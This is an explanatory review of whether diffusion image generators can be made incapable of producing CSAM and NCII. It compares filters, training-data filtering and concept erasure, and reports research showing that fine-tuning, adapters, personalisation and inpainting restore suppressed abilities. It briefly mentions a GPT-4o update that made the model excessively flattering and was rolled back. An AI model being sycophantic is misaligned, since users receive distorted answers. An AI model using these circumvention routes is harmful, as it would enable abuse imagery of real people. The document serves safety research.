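# Can generative models be made incapable of prohibited content, rather than merely unwilling to produce it?

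## What would it mean for a model to be incapable of an image?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written description into a picture or a clip. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. Most uses are harmless, but some people use them to make illegal material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Developers usually have the system refuse such requests. A system that refuses is still able to produce the image, so researchers have also tried to build models that cannot produce it for anyone. "Cannot" is harder to define than it seems, and its meaning depends a good deal on whether the user reaches the model through a company's service or has a copy of it.

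### Which content, and why two kinds dominate

Research on image safety commonly sorts unsafe pictures into seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence (Park, Lee and Shim, *Keep It CALM*, 2026). Engineers who remove concepts from finished models also target content outside these categories. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which presents one such removal method, lists artistic styles, the identities of particular people and whole classes of object alongside unsafe content.

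Park and colleagues also measured how the part of a generator that processes the prompt represents the seven categories. Its representations of them had about as little in common as those of unrelated harmless topics. A classifier the team trained to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones wrongly flagged 27% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects, such as medical emergencies and combat sports, but only 3.4% of other harmless terms. So there is probably no single "unsafe" ability to remove from a model. Developers would have to remove the ability to produce specific content, which may also damage the model's ability to produce closely related harmless content.

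*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines CSAM as material depicting the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen. Some legal definitions include fully synthetic pictures that involve no real child. NCII, by contrast, requires a real and identifiable adult who did not consent. This complicates any attempt to make a model incapable of producing NCII, because consent is not visible in a picture. A model that can depict nude adults and can also depict a given person has most of the abilities it needs to produce NCII, and each of those abilities has lawful uses.

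Most of the evidence on incapable models comes from these two kinds of content, partly for legal reasons. The harm from a violent or hateful picture often depends on what someone does with it, but Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that AI-generated CSAM is illegal in itself in most countries. Mai and colleagues add that generating a new image is itself a revictimisation. Taking the picture down later does not undo that, so a safeguard that acts before the picture exists is more valuable here than for other content.

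The other reason is volume. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of CSAM, received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. Platforms are legally required to file these reports, and their number may differ from the number of distinct images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, counts the images themselves. It identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

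### How a diffusion model makes a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the three-part design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators.

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers and can expand that array back into a picture. It throws away detail that the eye would not notice, which makes everything else cheaper. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Between the two sits the denoising network, and this is where most of the learning happens. During training the network receives the compressed version of a real picture with random noise mixed in, together with the picture's caption, and has to work out what the noise was. Training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) so as to make the following quantity as small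 as possible, on average over many pictures, captions and amounts of noise:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the compressed picture at noise level t, y is the caption, τ(y) is the text encoder's output for that caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The caption enters through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture use the words most relevant to it.

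To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The network repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it, with the prompt steering each step. The autoencoder then expands the result in a single pass. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different picture, so an "attempt" at an image means a prompt and a noise pattern together.

The network's weights hold a learned function from words and noise to pictures, rather than a collection of pictures that someone could delete one by one. This matters for any plan to remove an ability. Mai and colleagues cite a study that looked for memorised pictures among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples and recovered only 109 near copies.

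A model can also combine concepts it learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with none showing both, and the models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses. A model can therefore be capable of a kind of picture that its training data did not contain. In principle, the same holds for a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately.

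### What users can change

Users can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This shifts the model's weights towards whatever those examples show. Rather than alter the whole model, many users train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's output and that people can share separately. Adapters are often of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Personalisation is fine-tuning on a few pictures of one subject so that the model can place that subject in new scenes.

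All three have ordinary uses, such as matching a house style or showing a product in different settings. A fine-tuning attack uses the same techniques to undo a safeguard or to add an ability that the developer withheld. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that fine-tuning or personalisation typically takes less than an hour on modest hardware.

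Who can do this depends mainly on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through the provider's service. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but in general only someone who holds the weights can change the model without restriction.

### Guarding the service and guarding the weights

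A provider can add checks around a generator without changing the generator itself. *OPSD-Erase* describes filters that score the prompt before generation, checkers that score the finished image, and guidance that steers denoising away from unwanted content. With a closed model, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the user cannot switch the checks off. The provider can also watch for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts, and withdraw a model that causes problems.

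Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce these checks, because they are separate software that a person running the model at home can leave out. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the checker released with Stable Diffusion. The checker replaces offensive pictures with blank ones, but users can delete it from the program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can recall the published copies. It gives the example of OpenAI, which returned to an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it had released. This matters for images too because, according to the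 same paper, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.

Closed access lets a provider block content but doesn't ensure that it will. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after the launch of a one-click editing feature. The estimate rests on a sample, and "sexualised" is a broader class than "illegal", but it includes some 23,000 images of children. Many smaller services don't block such content either. Mai and colleagues cite an audit in which 70% of 155 face-swap services complied with requests to put a face into a nude image.

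### Blocked, suppressed or absent

"The model will not make this picture" can describe three different situations.

In the simplest case, the model can make the picture but is prevented from doing so. The obstacle may be one of the filters just described or training to decline such requests. Without that obstacle, the model can still make the picture as well as before.

Editing a trained model's weights can also suppress the ability, so that the usual prompts no longer produce the concept. But part of what the model learned remains, and another method may recover it. Mai and colleagues cite work in which inpainting, the redrawing of part of an existing picture, brought back nudity that researchers thought they had removed. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning language models has repeatedly undone ordinary suppression of this kind within dozens of steps, each a small update of the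 weights.

Or the ability may be absent, meaning that the network never learned the concept and anyone who wants it has to supply it. Creţu and colleagues found a natural example in Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion version 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but the model could draw it after they fine-tuned it on pictures of Sprigatito.

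A model that lacks a capability now can still be taught it later. It can also gain the capability when combined with another file. Mai and colleagues describe a general editing model and an adapter for one individual that together can generate prohibited content, although neither can alone. Testing only the base model would miss this.

### Why failed prompts prove little

A suppressed ability and an absent one look the same from outside, because the prompts fail in both cases. One successful image proves that a model is capable, but proving by testing that it is incapable would require trying every prompt with every pattern of starting noise, which, as Creţu and colleagues say, nobody can do. Nobody can prove it theoretically either, because the theory of what these models can do is not developed enough.

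If a tester makes 100 independent attempts to produce an image and all of them fail, the tester can be fairly confident that the true success rate is not much above 3%, because a model with a 3% rate would fail every time in only about one such test in twenty. But that estimate applies only to the way the tester wrote the prompts, not to a cleverer prompt or to a copy of the model that someone has fine-tuned.

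A tester may not lawfully make even one attempt to generate CSAM with a model. In the United States, generating it is illegal whatever the purpose. Of the groups that Kale and colleagues consider, only law enforcement is allowed to generate it, and police forces might lack the money or expertise to assess models. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM but not to test whether a model can generate it. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a defence for authorised testers, but Mai and colleagues say the defence is not yet in operation.

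Researchers therefore work with proxy concepts, harmless stand-ins for the illegal content. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses, reasoning that glasses, like nudity, change how recognisable a person is and how clearly the picture reads as a child. They acknowledge that their proxy always involves a face, which real abuse images need not show, and that nobody outside law enforcement can check whether the results carry over. Proxy results are decent evidence that a defence fails, since one that cannot stop a model from combining children with glasses gives little reason for trust, but they are weaker evidence that a defence works.

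To examine models without generating any images, a team from MIT and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn fed random data into models fitted with adapters and recorded how the adapters changed the internal computation. WebWire reports that the method identified every adapter in the test that had been specialised for CSAM. Hosting platforms can use the method to find files to remove, but it does not show that a general-purpose model is incapable of producing CSAM, because a model can have that ability without being specialised for it.

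### Incapability as a cost

Nobody can demonstrate that a model is incapable of producing an image, and fine-tuning can make it capable anyway, so researchers have mostly turned to measuring how much effort it takes to get the image. Henderson and colleagues took this approach early, aiming for a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They distinguished between making the adversary need more examples and making the training take longer. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the job sufficiently onerous.

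Creţu and colleagues turn this into a formal test, which they model on the security games of cryptography. An adversary plays against the model's developer, and a round goes as follows:

1. The adversary adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning, or leaves it alone.
2. The adversary draws a prompt and a pattern of starting noise from a chosen strategy.
3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image has the properties that the adversary wanted. If so, the adversary wins.

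Let r be the probability of winning with a single image. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The measure of difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

that is, the number of attempts that gives the adversary a 95% chance of at least one success. Suppose one attempt in four works. After ten attempts the chance of a success is 94.4%, just short, and after eleven it is 95.8%, so the answer is 11. If one attempt in a hundred works, the answer is 299. For small r the number is close to 3 divided by r.

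Attempts cost little, so the count needs converting into time. The full condition for a secure model is

t₁ + t₂ × n ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time to adapt the model, t₂ the time to generate and judge one image, and t_max a period that the developer considers long enough, for which the paper's example is 20 years. Generating an image takes seconds on a graphics processor. At an assumed five seconds per attempt, including the judging, the numbers come out like this for a model that the adversary has not adapted:

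| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | under a minute |
| 1% | 299 | about 25 minutes |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 42 hours |

A safeguard that fails once in a hundred attempts delays a user by less than half an hour on average. At the same pace, a 20-year delay would require a failure rate of around one in 42 million, and an adversary with many machines would succeed sooner. Creţu and colleagues warn against assuming that offenders have only the patience or resources of an average user, because they already take legal risks, may pool their money and may not mind waiting days.

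The formula also shows why closed and open models need different targets. With a closed model, the adversary usually cannot adapt anything, so t₁ is zero and the defence has to make n very large. Filters and account bans can help, although an adversary may open several accounts.

With an open-weight model, a large n is little use on its own. In the last row of the table, the unmodified model would take an adversary 42 hours. If an hour of fine-tuning lifts the success rate to 25%, the total time, including the fine-tuning, falls to an hour and one minute. The defence therefore has to make the model hard to adapt, and Creţu and colleagues set the target at an effort comparable to training a model from scratch. Resistance beyond that point gains nothing, because the adversary could train a new model instead.

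The judge in step 4 is the one part of the game that is hard to measure. The people who rated images for Creţu and colleagues did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child. An adversary may also want more than a match, such as a photorealistic image or the likeness of a particular person, and r falls with each added requirement. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a defence should aim to stop a model from producing what offenders would find useful, since preventing CSAM in an absolute sense may not even be decidable. As a result, in practice, a handful of attempts is enough to show that a defence has failed, but nobody has established how many would show that it is good enough.

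Open models, at least, are clearly still far from being incapable of producing prohibited images. Training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of processor-hours, while fine-tuning one of them takes less than a single processor-hour.

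## Can filtering the training data keep a model from learning prohibited content?

Training-data filtering removes every image of a chosen concept before training, so that the model has nothing to learn the concept from and no hidden remnant for a user to recover. It has worked much less well in image models than that suggests. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering made a withheld combination of concepts only slightly harder to reach by prompting, and hardly any harder once the user could fine-tune the model. Filtering worked much better in an experiment on language models, probably because a visual concept is easier to put back than a body of facts.

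### Why removing the illegal images is not enough

Illegal images have ended up in training data. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned web images, parts of which developers used to train Stable Diffusion. The search used digital fingerprints to match pictures to databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and classifiers to pick out likely new cases. It found many hundreds of known CSAM images and many new candidates that outside parties then verified. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, and that an open dataset like this is hard to clean after release because no central authority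 hosts the pictures.

Developers should remove such images whatever the effect on the model's abilities, because each one records the abuse of a real child and a model can sometimes reproduce a picture from its training data. But these images make up a tiny share of the billions in the dataset, and are probably not the main source of the model's ability to generate such content. A model can combine concepts it learned separately (compositional generalisation), as in the experiment with blonde people and glasses. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of recommendations written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, gives the combination of children and adult sexual content as an example. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how developers filter web datasets, concludes that the ability would remain even if all CSAM were removed from the data.

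Developers can also use composition to estimate the risk lawfully, though indirectly. Thorn suggests checking separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. If it does both readily and is generally good at combining concepts, it can probably combine these two. Thorn describes the evidence for this as partial, since researchers do not yet know when models succeed or fail at combining concepts.

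A filter that is meant to remove the ability therefore has to remove at least one of the components. Creţu and colleagues put this formally. Let D be the training dataset and C′ the set of concepts that the developer chooses to withhold. The developer deletes D_C′, which is every image showing at least one concept in C′, and trains the model on the rest:

D \ D_C′

A developer can remove a prohibited concept from the training data by filtering out one of its components. If an illegal image always contains both a child and sexual conduct, then deleting every image that shows a child deletes every illegal image, and so does deleting every image that shows sexual conduct. The developer has to decide which of the two the model can do without.

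### Which component to leave out

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) built an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters and concluded that it could make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They therefore published only a smaller model, trained on data from which they had removed images of people. Creţu and colleagues report that nobody on the GLIDE team could get the smaller model to draw a person, for harmful or harmless purposes.

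A model trained without images of people cannot produce CSAM or NCII on its own, and *Who's in and who's out?* notes that excluding people would also limit other deepfakes, such as those of politicians. But such a model is far less general than any image generator in commercial use. Removing people from a much larger dataset would also be less complete, because automatic detectors of people and faces make errors and have biases.

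The published GLIDE model also shows what can happen to a filtered model after release. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced the dataset of that name, describes fine-tuning GLIDE on roughly 25 million captioned web images. Those who fine-tuned it screened out likely sexual content, small images and non-English captions, but they list no filter for people. They wanted to improve an open model with more data, not to defeat a safeguard.

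Removing only children, or only sexual content, sacrifices fewer legitimate uses. A model trained without images of children cannot illustrate a school or a family, though it can still show adults doing almost anything. A model trained without sexual content loses some art and medical illustration along with the pornography. Creţu and colleagues chose to test removing children because they considered "a person under eighteen" a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to filter.

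The law draws a sharp line at the eighteenth birthday, but a photograph of a teenager doesn't show whether they have reached it. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, reports that its detectors of sexual content are about 95% accurate and that its age estimation generally performs worse (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*).

For NCII, the developer has less choice and can withhold only the sexual content, short of removing people altogether. The user supplies the victim's likeness, either by uploading a photograph or by personalising the model on a few pictures, so it makes no difference whether the victim was in the training data. Removing children does not help either, because the victims are adults. Sexual content is therefore the more useful component to remove, since removing it affects both kinds of material, but Creţu and colleagues measured only the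 effect of removing children.

### What developers do in practice

Thorn recommends that anyone training an open model make "best efforts" to keep depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. It rates the expected effect as significant, but warns that cleaning the data too aggressively could weaken the model for other uses. Many large companies have signed up to the principles behind this advice, but their pledge is weaker than the recommendation. It commits them to "addressing the risk" that the two kinds of content pose together, without requiring them to remove either.

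In the progress reports that Portnoff and Simpson collected, Google, Meta and OpenAI mostly describe removing CSAM. Google says it found a number of instances in its datasets in 2025, before training, and reported them. Metaphysic describes separating sexual content from depictions of children. Thorn did not audit any of these accounts.

Stable Diffusion 2 was an early attempt to withhold sexual content from an open image generator. Its developers left out training images that an automatic detector had scored highly for sexual content. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which the models still generated sexually explicit pictures.

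Black Forest Labs, whose founders worked on several of the most popular open image models, takes a similar approach today. The model card for its open-weight generator *FLUX.2 dev* describes filtering several categories of sexual material and known CSAM out of the training data. A longer account, *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), gives composition as one reason, because a user might otherwise combine lawful features into an unlawful image. The company does not mention removing other images of children.

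The same account gives indirect evidence of how much the filtering achieved. After the main training, the company fine-tuned the models to suppress unwanted concepts, and an outside firm tested them at several stages with nearly 4,000 prompts. The fine-tuning cut violating outputs by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. If those versions had learned from the same filtered data, as they presumably had, then filtering alone left about four to fifty times as many violations as the finished models had. The company says the tests could not directly measure how well the models resist fine-tuning or adapters, though it expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs.

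Outsiders can check little of this. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2. For the newer FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs had to complete a disclosure form under the EU's AI Act. The completed form, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video as training data. On illegal content, the company writes only that it follows the law and best practice through preprocessing, removing duplicates and filtering, and refers readers to a separate policy. It gives no detection rate, which matters a great deal at this scale.

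### How many children a filter misses

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images. Some estimated ages from faces or bodies. Others used a vision-language model, an AI system that can answer questions about images. A third group used only the caption, either matching keywords or asking a language model. The team also tried combinations.

They ran the comparison on two samples that people had labelled by hand. The larger held 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public dataset of web images with tidied captions. The labellers found a child in 1,675 of them and could not agree on 63. "Child" covered drawings and statues as well as photographs, and pictures showing only part of a body, because a model might learn a child's shape from any of these. The methods did as follows on this sample:

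| Method | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The word "child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Language model reading the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Vision-language model looking at the image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Vision-language model given both, plus a list of 556 keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Captions helped because they sometimes mentioned a child whom the image detector had missed. But the long keyword list also caused many of the false alarms, because it matched parts of longer words. For example, the keyword "brat" flagged captions containing "celebration".

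A filter that detects 93.9% of images of children would still leave many of them in a large dataset. If 7% of two billion images showed children, as in CC3M, there would be 140 million such images, and the filter would miss about 8.5 million. The number missed may be higher, because the same method found only 87.3% of the children in the second sample, which came from a less tidy dataset called LAION-Face. At that rate, nearly 18 million would remain.

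The method also raises many false alarms. The 35% comes from a sample of pictures with people in them. Across all of CC3M, the method removed 27.2% of images, and the team's estimates imply that only about a quarter of those showed a child.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than Creţu and colleagues suggest, at least for a large company. They calculate that checking over two billion images one at a time would take at least ten years with the methods they favour. But the vision-language method can run on many processors at once, and a thousand would finish in days. More processors would not find the children that the method misses. Checking by hand might, but the team considers that extremely expensive for such a large dataset. They suggest finding out which pictures teach a model what a child looks like and improving detection for those pictures, since a small figure in the distance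 may contribute little.

### What a model learns from what is left

To see how the missed images affect a model, the team trained models from scratch on 2.3 million images from CC3M and 34.3 million from LAION-Face. After filtering, an estimated 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. For each filtered model, the team trained an unfiltered one with the same design and settings, so that any difference between them would come from the filtering.

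The models used the Stable Diffusion 1 design. As is usual, the team trained only the denoising network and used a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder. Filtering therefore changed the denoising network's training data, but the text encoder had already learned from other data which words refer to children.

The proxy was an image of a child wearing glasses. The team removed children from the training data but left glasses in. Raters recruited online judged the images, and an image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The team then calculated how many attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

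It took 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model. These numbers fell to 9 and 7 when the team used a language model to improve the prompts automatically. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary with comments from Creţu, says filtering increased the number of attempts by up to about ten, which suggests the unfiltered model took around two.

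The increase from two attempts to twelve corresponds to a substantial drop in the success rate per image, from at least 78% to about 23%. It adds very little effort, because twelve attempts take one minute at the five seconds per attempt assumed earlier.

The filter had a larger effect on the apparent age of the children. Raters judged the children in the unfiltered models' images to be between seven and eight years old on average, and those in the filtered models' images to be about fifteen. The gap stayed above seven years after the team adjusted for image style and quality. One likely reason is that the detectors missed more teenagers than small children, so the filtered models learned what a child looks like mainly from teenagers.

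So 12 attempts probably understates what the filter achieved. Many of the successes must have been borderline, showing someone who might be sixteen or nineteen, and a rater needed only slight confidence to count them. Someone who wanted an unmistakable picture of a young child would have needed more attempts, although Creţu and colleagues do not say how many. They do treat age as one factor in whether an offender would find an image useful.

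The results are harder to extend to commercial models, which learn from roughly a hundred to a thousand times as many images. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on those models, because the same detector would leave more images of children in the training data and the models would be better at combining concepts. As they would predict, the model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed fewer attempts than the one trained on CC3M. But every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the detector missed about twice the share of children there as in CC3M, so dataset size may not be the only cause.

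### Fine-tuning and personalisation

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model on the images that the developer withheld. Within minutes, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, which are much easier to get than illegal ones. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts.

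Fine-tuning left small traces of the filter, which would give little reassurance to a developer who had filtered the data. Raters were still slightly less sure that the pictures showed a child in glasses, and the children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

Personalisation was harder to test ethically because it requires a real child. The team used public pictures of three child actors who became famous after the datasets were compiled, and first checked that the models could not already depict them. They did not think it right to show the results to outside raters, so five internal raters judged the images. The raters found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in whether the picture showed a child in glasses or in whether it resembled the actor.

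The test used only ten images for each child and model, so it could have missed a modest effect of filtering. But the result is unsurprising, since the likeness comes from the user's pictures and depends little on the training data. The same reasoning applies to adults, so a developer cannot prevent NCII by withholding particular faces from the training data.

### If the filter were perfect

These results might only mean that the detectors are not good enough yet. To test this, Creţu and colleagues ran a further experiment with Sprigatito, the cat-like Pokémon that was absent from Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and that the model could not draw from prompts alone. They fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, then prompted it to draw Sprigatito wearing glasses, a combination it had to compose on its own.

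They noticed that the name might be helping the model, because it contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat. So they scrambled the letters into a meaningless word and tried again. When they fine-tuned only the denoising network, the model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but it could not reliably add the glasses until they fine-tuned the text encoder too. In the end, one team member counted 87 successful images out of 100 with the real name and 85 out of 100 with the scrambled one.

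So even a filter that misses nothing gives little protection once the weights are public. The test is weakened by Sprigatito's resemblance to the many cats and cartoon characters in the model's training data, which scrambling the name did not change. A concept with no familiar parts might take longer to teach. But prohibited content does have familiar parts. A model trained without images of children can still generate adults, and one trained without sexual content can still generate the human body to some extent, so a user who fine-tunes either model does not start from nothing.

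Filtering out both components might work better, because an attacker would then have to restore both. Creţu and colleagues did not test this. They removed one component and left the other in, just as a real filter for children would leave sexual content in. Fine-tuning restored the missing component so easily that removing a second would help only if that one were far harder to restore.

### What else the model loses

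Filtering out pictures of children also removes examples of the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues looked for resulting damage by asking models trained on filtered and unfiltered data to generate images of a woman, a mother and a playground.

The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble generating playgrounds, probably because the filter had removed most pictures of them. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The CC3M model did not have this problem because more than half of the pictures in its dataset contain no people, so enough pictures of playgrounds survived the filter.

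Both models could still depict mothers, but the women looked older. Koltermann notes that the babies who often appeared with them in the unfiltered models were gone. On LAION-Face, women and mothers also appeared more often in paintings or other stylised images than in photographs. The team had the impression that more of the mothers wore head coverings, but did not measure this.

A standard measure of overall image quality did not change significantly in most cases. It averages over many subjects, so a developer who relied on it alone would probably miss the effect on images of mothers.

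The team then tried filters with far fewer false alarms, to test whether wrongly deleted images had caused the damage. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked older and the women were no longer more stylised. On CC3M, however, the new filter led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers, problems the old one had not caused. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from removing images of children, even when the filter makes few mistakes. A larger dataset would probably keep enough playgrounds for the model to learn the concept. But Creţu and colleagues expect the shifts in how the model depicts people to remain, because a filter always removes some kinds of picture more often than others.

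### A language model that stayed ignorant

On this evidence, filtering looks like a poor way to protect an open-weight model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about filtering text. They wanted language models with no knowledge of biological weapons, and they used a public set of quiz questions on related but harmless biology as a proxy for that knowledge.

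The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). Their filter began with a list of technical terms. Any document with at least two of them went to a classifier, which judged whether the text was about the unwanted subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list had caught, about 8% of those in the main training stage. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and the team found no loss of unrelated knowledge.

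The filtered models did about as well as chance when they evaluated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when the prompt listed all the options together, perhaps because some questions can be answered by spotting patterns in the options.

The team then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this well, while methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which contained no harmful content, also undid those methods but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

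The filtered models still answered correctly when the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding one of the suppression methods made the models worse at using such passages, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

The attack also used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion that the models had originally been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues have shown that an attacker needs more than that. Creţu and colleagues set a much higher standard for open-weight models, which is that an attacker might as well train a new one. No filtering experiment described here comes close to meeting it.

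### Why a picture may be easier to restore than a body of knowledge

The effect of filtering was undone within minutes in an image model but lasted through a long run of fine-tuning in a language model. The two experiments used different models, data and measures of success, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The following one is inferred from both sets of results, and neither team tested it.

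A visual concept is essentially one pattern. All 200 pictures of Sprigatito showed the same ears and colours, so the model could learn that pattern from repeated examples and then combine it with everything else it knew, including glasses. A technical subject consists of many separate facts, and learning one often doesn't help much with the next. Fine-tuning has to teach them more or less one at a time, and will miss any that the new text doesn't cover.

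The image model also has less to learn than the language model. It can already depict people, lighting and clothing, and if the filter was imperfect, its training data also included pictures of thousands of children. A language model trained without the relevant biology still learns grammar and general science, but these don't supply the missing facts, whereas pictures of adults supply most of what is needed to draw a teenager.

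The difference in how the two teams scored success probably widened the gap. An attacker who wants a picture can make a dozen and keep the best, since anyone can see which one worked. O'Brien and colleagues measured average accuracy over about a thousand questions, which is a stricter test. It is also closer to what a language model's user needs, because someone who doesn't know the subject cannot tell which of twelve answers is right.

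If this is correct, filtering should work best where the user lacks the withheld information and could not recognise it either. That may be true of a novice asking about dangerous biology, but not of someone who wants a sexual image of a former partner and has photographs of her on his phone. The photographs give an image editor what its training data lacked, as the supplied passage did for the language model. The developer has then withheld only the sexual content, and other people can supply that in an adapter that the user only has to download.

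## How do concept erasure and unlearning change a trained model?

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who finds an unwanted ability in a finished model would need to train a new one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the filtered training run behind Stable Diffusion 2 took 150,000 processor-hours. Concept erasure changes the finished model instead, often within minutes, and some methods need only the name of the concept. With the best methods, the model almost never produces nudity on ordinary prompts and draws other things about as well as before. Most methods change how the model responds to words but do not remove what it learned about pictures.

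### What "unlearning" can mean

Researchers often call concept erasure "unlearning", a word that first meant removing the influence of one person's data from a model without discarding what it had learned from thousands of others. Researchers wanted to do this because European privacy law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. With generative models, the word also came to mean stopping a model from producing certain outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against treating these as one goal, because achieving one does not achieve the other.

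The strictest way to remove data is to train a new model from scratch without it, which researchers call the "gold standard". Some procedures give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer has to plan for them before the original training. Others adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result resembles a retrained model. Nearly all of these procedures were designed for classifiers and don't transfer easily to generative models.

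Suppression makes an output less likely without guaranteeing anything about the data. A developer can suppress outputs by changing the weights or by adding something around the model. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach. Its system compares a prompt with sets of harmful and harmless prompts, finds the part of the picture that carries the harmful meaning, and edits only that part. The user receives a harmless picture instead of a refusal, so an attacker learns less about where the boundary lies. But the model's weights are unchanged, so this protects a provider's service and not a downloaded copy.

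Bogen and colleagues illustrate the gap between removal and suppression with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. It is unclear how much data a developer would have to remove to prevent this. Preventing images of Spider-Man might mean deleting comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, and the model would also lose the ability to draw many other things.

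Suppression, by contrast, leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law that requires deletion. With CSAM, a developer has reason both to remove the illegal images from the training data and to suppress the outputs.

The concept-erasure methods below all suppress concepts by changing the model itself. Gandikota and colleagues describe their own method this way, and say it does not simulate the absence of known training images, since a model may have learned a concept like nudity from a large and unknown part of its data.

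### Training a model to steer away from a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reverses classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators already use to make pictures match their prompts more closely. At each denoising step, a generator usually estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and classifier-free guidance exaggerates that pull.

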